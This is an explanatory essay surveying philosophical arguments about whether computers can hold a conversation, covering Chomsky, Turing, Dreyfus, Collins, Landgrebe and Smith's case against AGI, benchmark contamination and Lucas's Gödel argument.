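Carchidi finds that language models fall short on all three marks. They are tied to stimuli, because they produce output when they receive input and don't decide to keep quiet or start a conversation. They can produce endless new sentences, but he doubts that these express thoughts. Their replies suit the situation, but he calls this merely functional, because engineers adjusted the models to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

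*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* extends this verdict to agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Moltbook, a social network for agents, launched in January 2026, and within days agents had written more than 120,000 posts there, some about a religion called Crustafarianism. The paper points out that people had registered the agents and told them to post, and that the software prompted them at intervals to take part. It likewise calls an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős "productive, but unfree".

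Suppose that a language model and a friend both answer the question about the play with "The costumes were lovely." On this view the model was impelled because a question prompted its answer, but the same question prompted the friend's. The friend could have stayed silent or spoken first, but so could a program with a clock, a camera and the option of not replying. If the clock counts as a stimulus for the program, hunger and the end of the play should count as stimuli for the friend. The defenders' best answer is that we can identify the machine's trigger independently, whereas we can only guess at the friend's afterwards. But this may be a difference in what we know about the two speakers rather than in how they work, since engineers can inspect a machine's records and nobody can do the same with a brain.

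The argument also doesn't limit what a machine can say. On the 2026 paper's account, a model would be unfree even if it understood that its disproof was correct, so no remark, however apt, could count as evidence of freedom. According to the paper, there is also no barrier to language models having large effects on society and the economy.

*Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023), which takes its title from Chomsky's account of Descartes, lists the positions still open now that machines can imitate the use of language. One can say that machine language will always differ from human language in some vital respect, accept that machines think as well as we do, or explain what a talking machine still lacks. Carchidi's stimulus-freedom is an attempt at such an explanation.

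Chomsky's own complaints about language models are mostly about a different issue, how children learn language. In an interview, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), he said that the models can't shed light on this because they need astronomical amounts of text and do "just as well with impossible languages", which no child could pick up in the normal way. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) also contrasts how little input a child needs with how much training these models get.

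Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim about impossible languages. They altered English texts in various unnatural ways and trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on the results. The models had more trouble learning the impossible languages than ordinary English, which contradicts Chomsky's claim that they learn both "just as well". Carchidi answers that the models still learned the impossible languages to some extent, which people can't do except as a kind of puzzle. The outcome matters little for conversation, because being able to learn a bizarre language as well wouldn't make a speaker any worse at talking with a friend about a play.

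### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing discussed the claim about rules in 1950 as "the argument from informality of behaviour". In its crudest form, the argument is that people would be no better than machines if they lived by a definite set of rules, but there is no such set, so people are not machines. This is invalid because people could lack such a set and still be machines, just as an animal that isn't a poodle may still be a dog.

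Turing repaired the argument by replacing these rules of conduct with the laws of nature that apply to people's bodies, which he called laws of behaviour. He accepted that anything with a complete set of such laws is some sort of machine, so the argument becomes valid. But the premise that people have no such laws is much harder to defend, because we could only look for them by scientific observation, and we could never say that we had searched enough.

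Turing gave an example of how hard laws of behaviour can be to discover. He had written a program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried. The program followed exact rules, but an observer might not find them in a thousand years. Chomsky's point against Skinner is weak for the same reason, since a remark that nobody can predict may still have a cause.

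### Dreyfus on skill

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that skilled behaviour can't be formalised, starting with *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. With his brother Stuart, an engineer, he later described how people become experts. A learner driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor has set. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the car, usually without thinking about it, and may be unable to state the rule. Most AI programs at the time consisted of rules that programmers had written, and Dreyfus thought they contained the learner's knowledge but not the expert's.

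Dreyfus argued not only that experts are bad at explaining themselves, but also that any rule needs judgement about when it applies. "If you disliked the play, praise something minor" is decent advice, but it fails if the friend sewed the costumes, or is a director who has asked for an honest opinion. We could add a rule for directors, but then we would need another for deciding whether this director really means it. He thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and the customs they grew up with already make some things stand out as important.

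Even if skilled people don't consult rules, which is quite plausible, a formal system might still be able to do what they do. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi worked out how cyclists keep their balance. They steer into a series of slight curves, and for a given amount of lean, the sharpness of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, but the formula describes what they do, and an engineer could use it to build a robot that rides a bicycle. Dreyfus knew that a formula may describe a skill even if nobody uses the formula to perform it. He also allowed that a computer might in principle simulate the physics of a brain, though he thought it hopeless in practice.

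A language model works on two levels in much this way. It calculates probabilities for the next token by converting words into long lists of numbers, then multiplying and adding them in a fixed order. A Turing machine can do all of this arithmetic. But the instructions contain nothing about plays, costumes or tact, and the engineers can't turn the numbers into a list of rules for when to drop a hint. The regress doesn't arise either, because the machine needs no judgement to decide when to multiply. So a system that follows exact rules can still produce conversation, even if nobody can state the rules of conversation itself.

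Being able to state the rules of a language isn't a fair test of a speaker. In a 2023 newspaper essay quoted by Mirfakhraie, Chomsky and two co-authors complained that programs like ChatGPT "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". But *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements about grammar.

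Turing expected that a talking machine would have to learn. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might write a program to pass his test in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He preferred to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. He expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it, which is true of the people who train language models. To the objection that a machine's rules can't change, he answered that learning changes lesser rules while the basic ones stay fixed. He compared this to the United States Constitution, under which ordinary laws can change.

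By 1992 Dreyfus accepted that artificial neural networks, which learn from examples, need no written rules. But he argued that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared human needs, emotions and something like a human body. Someone walking home from the theatre might explain what was wrong with the play by mentioning a stiff back and a growing wish for the interval. However, many novels and reviews describe bored audiences, and a machine could learn from them what boredom leads people to say. The argument about rules can't settle whether a speaker has to share a need or only know about it, but researchers can investigate that question with experiments.

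### Collins and life in a society

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that the missing ingredient is social. GCRI's *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of a review of his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, places the book in Dreyfus's tradition of criticism from outside the field. Collins's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language belongs to a society, and its usage changes as people talk.
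2. Speakers become and stay fluent by taking part in that society, since no fixed description can keep up with it.
3. Computers of the present kind can't take part fully.
4. So they won't be fully fluent.

Suppose a newspaper reviewed a disastrous musical last week under the headline "Lovely costumes", and everyone in town has been quoting it since. The friend's reply is now a joke and a much harsher verdict than it would have been a month ago. A machine whose information about English ended last year would miss this, as would a person who had spent the past six months at sea.

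Collins disagrees with Dreyfus about how much the body matters. He spent many years talking with physicists who look for gravitational waves, but didn't do their work. In 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist. Seven couldn't tell them apart, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. If a person can learn to discuss a practice this well through talk alone, a machine that can't attend a play might still learn to discuss one. But Collins learned from live conversation, and he had already had a human upbringing.

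Language models have made the third premise harder to defend. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) says they have become startlingly better at handling language and could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. His remaining complaint in that paper is that they have no moral compass and give made-up answers as fluently as facts.

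### Designed machines and learned machines

In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) combine the argument from upbringing with a mathematical one. They claim that an "out-of-the-box" Turing machine, one whose abilities come entirely from its designers, will never pass a long Turing test, and that learning is fundamentally different from computation.

The mathematical part uses a limited version of the halting problem. With all programs in a numbered list and a chosen limit of, say, 10, the task is to fill in a table of 100 entries showing which of the first ten programs stop on each of ten inputs. A correct table exists, but it still has to be found. Edmonds and Gershenson's learner begins by marking every entry "doesn't stop". It runs all 100 cases for one step, then two, then three, and so on, changing an entry whenever a program stops. Any program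 that stops does so after finitely many steps, so the table eventually becomes correct and never changes again, but the learner has no way to detect when this has happened.

The same procedure works for a table of any size. But no Turing machine can take the size as input, print the correct table and stop. If one could, we could tell whether any given program stops on any given input by asking for a table big enough to include that case. Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that a machine can learn something no Turing machine can compute.

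The proof is correct, but the learner is itself a short program, which Edmonds and Gershenson print in full, and a Turing machine can run it for ever. They have found a difference between a computation that must finish with a definite answer and one that may keep revising its answer. Logicians had studied the second kind, computing by trial and error, since 1965. Edmonds and Gershenson expect formalists to object along these lines, and reply that the difference between finishing and carrying on is the whole point. But that difference doesn't help a speaker. The friend outside the theatre wants an answer within a few seconds, and an ordinary computation will have produced whatever is in the learner's table by then.

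Edmonds and Gershenson also draw on the social intelligence hypothesis, which holds that human brains evolved mainly to help us live in groups that share knowledge. If so, they argue, the ability to converse depends on a huge amount of detail that people pick up as they grow into a culture, more than any designer could write into a machine. A machine would also need a long period of learning among people.

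They accept that engineers could "compile" the results of such learning into a Turing machine. But this machine would be static, like a person who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. It might do well for an hour, but a week later it wouldn't remember that you had already discussed the play.

Language models are partly like this. Training stops before the public uses them, but a model can still refer back to anything in the text it is working from. Fortnow's figure for a leading model is a million tokens, or very roughly sixty hours of non-stop talk, which is plenty for a conversation on a walk home but too little for a friendship. For longer memory, engineers can let the system keep notes or train it further. The theory of computation doesn't require a compiled machine to stop learning, because engineers can compile the learning procedure along with what the machine has learned. The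 program would then contain both Turing's constitution and its changeable laws.

### How much upbringing text can supply

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models with writing, print and internet search, because all of them give people access to what others have made. A model's training data includes advice columns, quarrels, plays and reviews of plays, so it contains far more awkward questions and tactful answers than any child hears. Engineers also collect people's ratings of a model's replies and adjust the model towards the preferred ones, which is a little like teaching manners. This kind of upbringing seems sufficient for the reply about the costumes, because the hint relies on widely shared customs that people have often written about.

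Turing's child machine may not need to be taught the way children usually are. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Correction and conversation meet this condition, but reading alone doesn't.

Text also leaves a great deal out. Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, compare the data that models gather with the way scientists build knowledge, much of which passes between specialists in conversation and never reaches print. In more intimate examples from an essay in The Hinternet (2025), five-year-old twins call cows "bows" to get a reaction from their mother, and a lover murmurs "I'm cleepy" at bedtime. According to the essay, such private play is the essence of language, and contracts and minutes are late, specialised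 uses of it. On this view, AI will master the grammar of Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Uzbekistan, but not what the language means emotionally to one particular five-year-old.

Two friends who once sat through a terrible opera together might use "The costumes were lovely" to mean "Let's never speak of this." No training data contains that code, but a stranger wouldn't understand it either, and we don't say that strangers can't converse. A machine could learn the code as a new friend would, by hearing the story and remembering it. Whether it could feel the affection in the phrase may be a separate question.

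People also change the language because they have something at stake. *Large Models of What?* (2024) cites "algospeak", the wording people adopt online to get past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". It takes this as evidence that language is an activity in which people have their own risks and purposes, and that language models aren't agents of this kind. A model can pick up "unalive" once people use it, but it had no posts at risk of removal when they invented the word, and it won't lose a friend if its remark about the costumes goes down badly. Training on human text and reactions therefore supplies most of the common culture, some of the correction and very little of the personal history. A machine could gain more of that history by taking part in people's lives over months or years.

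### Which arguments would limit a computer

If Dreyfus is right about rules, programmers can't make a machine converse by writing out what to say and when. If Edmonds and Gershenson are right about culture, programmers can't put in everything by design, however long they work. Both limits apply to hand-written programs, and a program that learns can avoid them. Collins's argument, if sound, would also count against a learned program that had too little contact with people. But the argument concerns where a program gets its information, and a society could let a computer join its conversations without changing what computers can compute.

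Chomsky's argument would apply to all computers only if "stimulus-free" meant that a remark has no cause, inside or outside the speaker. Every step a computer takes depends on its state and input or on a random choice, so no computer could speak freely in that sense. Neither could a brain governed entirely by physical causes and chance. Even then, the argument would limit only how a machine's remarks come about. The machine could still make the same remarks, since a row of the giant table can hold "The costumes were lovely" whether or not anything caused the friend to say it.

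## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that conversation cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no software will succeed at conversation. Hand-written rules may never be enough, and they argue that programs that learn from examples, which don't need such rules, will fail too. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their argument is the most detailed modern one that uses conversation to conclude that there will be no Singularity.

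Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't believe that people have a soul, an uncomputable kind of insight or any other faculty beyond physics. They claim that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can produce a good enough model of a person in conversation, either by writing equations or by training a network. If they are right, a suitable program might exist mathematically, like the giant table of conversations, but engineers would never find it.

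### Why an AGI would have to talk

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, give the argument in four steps:

1. There can be no mathematical model of the behaviour that occurs in human dialogue.
2. So no computer program can implement one.
3. A machine has to be able to emulate human dialogue to count as an AGI.
4. So there can be no AGI.

Many people would agree that a machine able to talk about anything must be generally intelligent. The third step is the converse, that a generally intelligent machine must be able to talk. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two advocates of AGI, had denied this, saying that general intelligence need not imitate the human kind. They defined it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith object that this definition would count a millimetre-long worm with 302 nerve cells as intelligent,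 because it can reproduce in a compost heap. They think it is safer to start from human intelligence, and language is what sets humans apart.

They also ask what anyone would use an AGI for. A robot that moves goods would have to understand a shouted warning, a machine that handles insurance claims would have to understand letters, and one that deals with customers would have to talk. All three need comprehension, but only the last needs dialogue. And a machine that was of little use to a business that deals with the public could still be very good at physics. Defining "AGI" to include conversation doesn't settle what a machine that can't converse could do.

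Landgrebe and Smith set a high standard for conversation. The machine must speak aloud and see the other person's face and gestures. It must be able to keep the conversation going for any length of time and do more than answer questions. The other person must never have to make the special effort that people make when they talk to machines.

### Three hurdles

The first obstacle is that no known type of mathematical model fits a dialogue. Suppose Mary and Jack are talking, and in the seventh round Mary says something that Jack can understand only by thinking back to the third. It reminds him of an experience she has never heard about, and he replies by mentioning it. Mary can't see how his reply relates to what she said, though it makes sense to Jack.

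Landgrebe and Smith compare this exchange with the two kinds of explicit model available for processes that unfold in time. Differential equations describe how quantities such as heat change, but they work best with a few variables, and a dialogue has far too many. Models of random processes, such as those economists use for share prices, typically assume that each change is independent of the past and that the statistics stay the same over time, but neither assumption holds for Mary and Jack's conversation.

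The second problem is a lack of data. Engineers can train a spam filter because people repeatedly sort their email in much the same way, producing plenty of examples to learn from. Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so no collection could be large enough. Smith and Landgrebe (2021), in *Neural Chitchat*, give the example "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall." British tourists on their way to the battlefields of the Somme might say this, and so might two Oklahoma truck drivers going from Paris, Texas, to Abbeville, Louisiana. We can collect plenty of conversations, but very few from any one such situation.

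The third hurdle is that much of a conversation never appears in the record. A transcript may show that one friend said "The costumes were lovely" and the other said "That bad?", but not the reasoning that connects the two remarks. Even plain sentences rely on knowledge that nobody states. Landgrebe and Smith give the example "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", followed by "But the otter caught it because it was slow." A reader who knows that salmon eat smelt and otters eat salmon will take the salmon to be quick in the first sentence and slow in the second.

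People face the second and third hurdles too. Most of the sentences they hear in a week are new to them, and they can't observe what a friend is thinking. Children still learn to talk from what people say and do. A listener's reply can reveal how they understood a remark, and "That bad?" shows quite clearly how the friend took the remark about the costumes. One mention of Interstate 49 is enough to distinguish the truck drivers from the tourists. A learner needs examples that are similar enough to generalise from, and we need experiments to find out how similar they must be. In 2019, GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly, but later systems have done far better.

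The first hurdle also contains a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say that each remark is "erratic", like the decay of a radioactive atom, and unrelated to the events before it. But Jack's reply depends on many earlier events, including Mary's remarks and his own past. Radioactive decay is also one of the easiest processes in physics to model, because an atom's chance of decaying in the next second doesn't depend on its age. In the same paper, they cite decay as something that differential equations model well.

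### Putting the past into the present

The most technical part of the first hurdle concerns the Markov property. A process has this property if its next step depends only on its present state, so that knowing the earlier history wouldn't improve a forecast:

Pr(next state | present state and all earlier states) = Pr(next state | present state).

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a dialogue doesn't have the Markov property if its "state" is just the latest remark. But whoever builds the model decides what counts as the state. Suppose tomorrow's weather depends on both today's and yesterday's. A model whose state is only today's weather will miss yesterday's effect, but a model whose state is both days' weather has the Markov property. Similarly, the state of a conversation can be everything anyone has said so far. Each new word then leads to a new, slightly longer state.

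Language models work this way, so a remark from the third round is as available to them as one from the seventh, as long as the whole conversation fits within the model's context window.

Jack's private memory isn't in the text, but Mary doesn't know about it either. She has to respond only after he brings it up, and the same would be true of a machine in her place. A machine in Jack's place would need something of its own to bring up. A program could keep this in a hidden store of notes and count it as part of the state.

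Larger states make the probabilities harder to estimate. There are so many possible conversations that almost none occurs twice, so nobody can find the probabilities by counting. The model has to treat similar conversations in similar ways, and its measure of similarity may be poor. So dependence on the past doesn't make conversation impossible to model, but there is no guarantee that anyone can learn a good model from the available data.

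### The argument of the book

In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith make a broader argument, which applies to the whole brain. Slightly simplified, it runs:

- **A1.** An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
- **A2.** The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- **B1.** To emulate a system's behaviour, we need a mathematical model that lets us predict that behaviour.
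- **B2.** It is impossible to build such models of complex systems.
- **B3.** The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
- **B4.** So we can't emulate them.
- **C.** So an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith extend their argument to the Singularity, which would require a machine that can engineer a more intelligent machine. At first, this machine would have to persuade people to help it. They argue that only an AGI could do this, and that since an AGI is impossible, so is the Singularity. Conversation therefore has two roles in the argument, as part of what makes a machine an AGI and as the means by which the machine would get people's help.

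"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, lists the seven features the book attributes to complex systems. Such a system's parts come and go, and they interact in different ways depending on what they are. All four fundamental forces of physics act in it together. A steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so tiny differences can grow into large ones, and it is non-ergodic. The weather and the stock market are typical examples.

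Landgrebe and Smith regard languages and societies as complex systems that are themselves made up of complex systems. To show how much a machine would have to deal with, they cite a 1951 study in which psychologists recorded one day in the life of Raymond, a seven-year-old boy in Kansas. The record takes up about 450 pages, and everything Raymond does in it belongs to a particular setting. A machine that lived among people would face as many settings, each with different manners and morals, and Landgrebe and Smith believe no one could collect a representative sample to train it on.

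Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, praised the book's rigour and depth in an endorsement. More than eighteen authors contributed to a special issue of the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* about it, according to the University at Buffalo's *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith*. Janna Hastings calls the book "important, dense and far-reaching" in her introduction to that issue, *In Our Own Image* (2024). Simon finds the book's main argument original but doubts several of the premises.

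### A gamble that ruins most people

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case and put ergodicity at its centre. A process is ergodic if its average along one long history equals the average over all its possible histories. If X(t) is the quantity at time t, and E[X] is the average over all histories, then

(1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows without limit.

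Their everyday example is a bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so you would learn the same from following one molecule for that long as from a snapshot of them all. This is no longer true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

They also borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly tosses a coin, multiplying their wealth by 1.5 for heads or by 0.6 for tails. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the player's expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with £100 and gets one head and one tail ends up with £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. The typical factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

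After 100 rounds, the average over all possible histories is about £13,000, but the middle player has about 52 pence. Roughly 86 players in 100 have lost money, and a few lucky players with fortunes pull the average up. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what is likely to happen to any one player.

A computer can nevertheless simulate this gamble in a few lines of code, generating as many realistic histories as anyone wants and calculating the exact probability of every outcome. So a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", whose behaviour lacks recurrent patterns. But then the obstacle to modelling is the lack of patterns, and the mismatch between the two averages does not support their conclusion.

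An even simpler example shows that neither ergodicity nor predictability implies the other. A drawer holds two trick coins, one with two heads and one with two tails. Someone takes out a coin at random and tosses it forever. Each possible history is all heads or all tails, but the average over histories is half heads, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone who sees the first toss can predict all the rest. Tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, but nobody can predict the next one.

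Each person has habits of speech that an average over all English speakers would miss, but a new acquaintance starts to notice them within a few sentences. Conversation also has many recurring patterns, such as greetings, apologies, complaints about the weather and polite praise for bad plays.

### When the future differs from the past

Ergodicity matters to Landgrebe and Smith because of what it implies about learning. When engineers train a model f, they make its average error on n examples as small as they can:

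(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x<sub>1</sub>), y<sub>1</sub>) + … + ℓ(f(x<sub>n</sub>), y<sub>n</sub>)].

Here x is an input, y is the right output, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from y. A small error on the training examples implies a small error on later cases only if those cases are drawn from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in a non-ergodic world they never are, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

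Landgrebe and Smith express the mismatch as D<sub>1</sub> ∪ D<sub>0</sub> ≠ D<sub>0</sub>, where D<sub>0</sub> is the set of cases in the training data and D<sub>1</sub> is the set of cases the model is used on. Read literally, this means only that some cases in use are new. That is also true of spam filters, which work because new spam resembles old spam. The more serious worry is that the patterns themselves may change. Spammers learn new tricks, and a newspaper headline can change what "lovely costumes" means within a week. Engineers can retrain the model or give it the week's news, though they will always be slightly behind the changes.

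Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But a brain also has only a finite past to learn from, its own and its ancestors'. If a brain, which is a physical system, can still cope with new situations, then a changing world doesn't make coping impossible for physical systems in general. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith can't reply that people have something non-physical. They would have to identify a feature of brains that no program could reproduce well enough, and the difference between the future and the past isn't such a feature.

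Landgrebe and Smith expect better tests to prove them right, because they think machines won't cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from the training material. Taken literally, this describes input that machines receive all the time, since almost any conversation longer than a minute or two is one that nobody has had before.

In the 2025 edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith keep the core argument unchanged, apply it to large language models, and add a discussion of practical know-how, which people exercise without being conscious of it. They think no one could ever collect training data for this kind of skill. In 2026, they describe language models as *partial* models of a complex system, which get the syntax mostly right but can't capture everything a brain does.

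### Predicting a friend and answering one

Premise B1 requires a model that predicts behaviour, but predicting what a speaker will say is a different task from speaking. Even an acquaintance of thirty years might not have predicted the friend's remark about the costumes. A machine in the friend's place would only have to come up with one of many suitable replies.

Landgrebe and Smith treat a machine's reply as a prediction of the next move, and count it as accurate if it matches what people expect. But giving a reply that people would accept is far easier than predicting what Jack will say next. Jack's own reply was perfectly good, even though it would have failed a test of prediction because Mary didn't expect it.

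Simon makes a similar distinction with hurricanes. No model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build models that simulate hurricanes with realistic general features. Copying one person exactly, so that the person can live on in a computer, may require the first kind of model, one that predicts a particular case. An AGI would need only the second kind. Chaos is much less of a problem there, because a simulated hurricane can diverge from the real one and still behave as hurricanes generally do.

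Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, attacks premise A2 by distinguishing simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever method. It emulates the other if it also goes through the same internal steps. He thinks most AI researchers want only simulation. People's abilities vary widely, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within that range.

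The book's examples of failure are a machine that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question, and one that doesn't understand a pun. Rapaport points out that people also say the wrong thing under pressure, and that many miss puns. He adds that nobody can act on a complete model of the world, because it would contain far too much detail. For example, a balloonist doesn't need to know about every atom in the balloon.

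Landgrebe and Smith have since replied that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. They say that nobody can model even a parrot that meets a new situation while looking for food, at *any* level of exactness. This reply avoids Rapaport's objection, but it makes their claim much easier to refute. If they mean that no model can do even a fair job, then a chatbot that does a fair job counts against them, whereas its flaws would have counted in their favour if only a perfect model would do.

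Simon finds a related ambiguity in the claim that people "cope" with complex systems such as the weather. If coping requires accurate predictions, people don't cope, since hurricanes and stock market crashes regularly surprise them. If rough guesses are enough, they may be enough for a machine too. He also doubts that complexity is beyond software. The Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a few simple rules, produces patterns that arguably have all seven marks of a complex system, and a neural network has several of these marks during training. He ends his review by saying that he is afraid of AI.

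### Impossible, or just unknown?

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, under the laws of physics, and for mathematical reasons. They place AGI in the last and strongest category, along with a program that solves the halting problem. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

According to Rapaport, they have shown much less. He separates two claims:

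- Nobody *now knows* a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- There *cannot be* such a method.

The argument needs the second claim, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the first. The book reviews the existing methods, finds that each falls short, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no breakthrough will come, but it offers no proof like the one for the halting problem. A perpetual motion machine would break a well-established physical law, but Rapaport knows of no law that an AGI would break.

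Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022) that a breakthrough would have to be more important than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport replies that before calculus, people could have said the same about physics. He also doubts that the book's review of methods is complete, since it lists only three types of logic that a computer can handle and he names three more. One of them, relevance logic, featured in AI research that lasted some forty years at the university where he and Smith both worked.

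Premise B2 is also close to true by definition. Rapaport quotes a passage from the book that describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. Under that definition, B2 is trivial, but B3 assumes what the argument was meant to prove about the brain. If "complex" just means having the seven marks, B3 is plausible, but B2 needs a proof.

A talking machine may not need new mathematics. Language models use ordinary arithmetic, and engineers built them without first discovering equations for conversation. Landgrebe and Smith accept that training can produce models that no person could have written, but say that these models remain tied to their training data. The dispute therefore depends on how well such models generalise, which mathematics alone hasn't settled.

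### Universal approximation and simulated brains

Defenders of AGI have two theoretical replies, and Landgrebe and Smith answer both. One reply relies on the universal approximation theorem, proved in 1989. According to the theorem, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen margin of error, some neural network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin everywhere in the region. If conversation is a function from what a person hears to what the person says, some network can approximate it.

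Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves the network exists, but not that training will find it. They are right, and the giant table of conversations has the same weakness. They add, less convincingly, that the theorem covers a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas life is open-ended and its patterns change. The input can include the date, the setting and the conversation so far, which accounts for some of the change, and a function can give probabilities for many replies instead of a single answer.

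The other reply relies on the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. If a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, it can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith have three answers:

1. The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
2. To simulate a brain, we would need its equations and the exact starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, as well as everything around it that affects it. We have no way to measure this.
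3. Even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one history, and couldn't forecast an open environment.

The first two answers are fair, and the second is a good reason not to expect anyone to build a talking machine by copying a brain particle by particle. But it doesn't apply to a machine that learns to talk in another way. The third answer seems to concede the argument, because a person also follows only one history and can't forecast an open environment. If a simulated brain did what a real one does, it would answer the question about the play, which is all it was asked to do.

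The second answer also limits what they can claim. They say they don't regard a complex system's behaviour as uncomputable once somebody knows its equations and starting state. Yet in the same paper they say that processes nobody can model mathematically "are not computable". In the standard sense of the word, a process is computable if a program for it exists, even if nobody can find that program. Their argument is about what people can find out, so it doesn't establish a limit on what computers can compute.

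### Contaminated tests

High scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks, are the usual evidence that machines are becoming generally intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith argue that these scores prove little because many of the questions and answers are on the internet and end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored about 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised answers raise a model's score, while broken tests lower it.

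A successor, SWE-bench Pro, uses some private code that the models can't have been trained on. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out in 2025, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. But the new problems are longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so contamination explains only part of the gap. In another study they cite, commercial models could predict the wording of wrong answers that researchers had removed from multiple-choice questions, which would be hard for a model that hadn't been trained on the test.

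Contamination can't explain every success, because a model can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. Landgrebe and Smith say that a flawed test can't establish that a model has an ability, but doesn't show that the ability is missing. They also agree that the failures of benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

Most of these tests have little to do with conversation. The closest is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public type anything they like and vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. An audit found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the votes measure how persuasive a reply is to a typical user with a typical question. Persuasiveness is a useful social skill, but a vote on a single reply doesn't test whether a machine would still make sense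 after an hour, or would remember in the seventh round what Mary said in the third.

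## Whether insight or consciousness lifts human speech above computation

Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that people have any ability beyond physics, though other critics of AI come closer to claiming this. Some hold that mathematicians have an insight that no program could reproduce, and others that people understand and feel what they say, whereas a program only rearranges symbols.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

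The case for insight starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all so exact that a machine could check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

For any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that in effect means "F can't prove this statement". Suppose F did prove G. Anyone can check a proof in F by calculation, so F could prove that this proof exists. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

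The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument about people:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and works by definite rules, so the arithmetic it can produce matches what some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent, it can't produce that system's Gödel sentence as a truth.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
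4. So the person is not that machine.
5. The same applies to any other machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

The obvious objection is that the machine could be given the missing sentence as an extra axiom. Lucas replies that this makes a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. An engineer could program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences indefinitely, but a finite rule generates all of them, so the enlarged system still has a sentence it can't prove. Turing had thought such victories petty, because a person wins them over only one machine at a time. Lucas answers that he is asking only whether a mind and a machine could be the same, not which is better.

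### Can we know that we are consistent?

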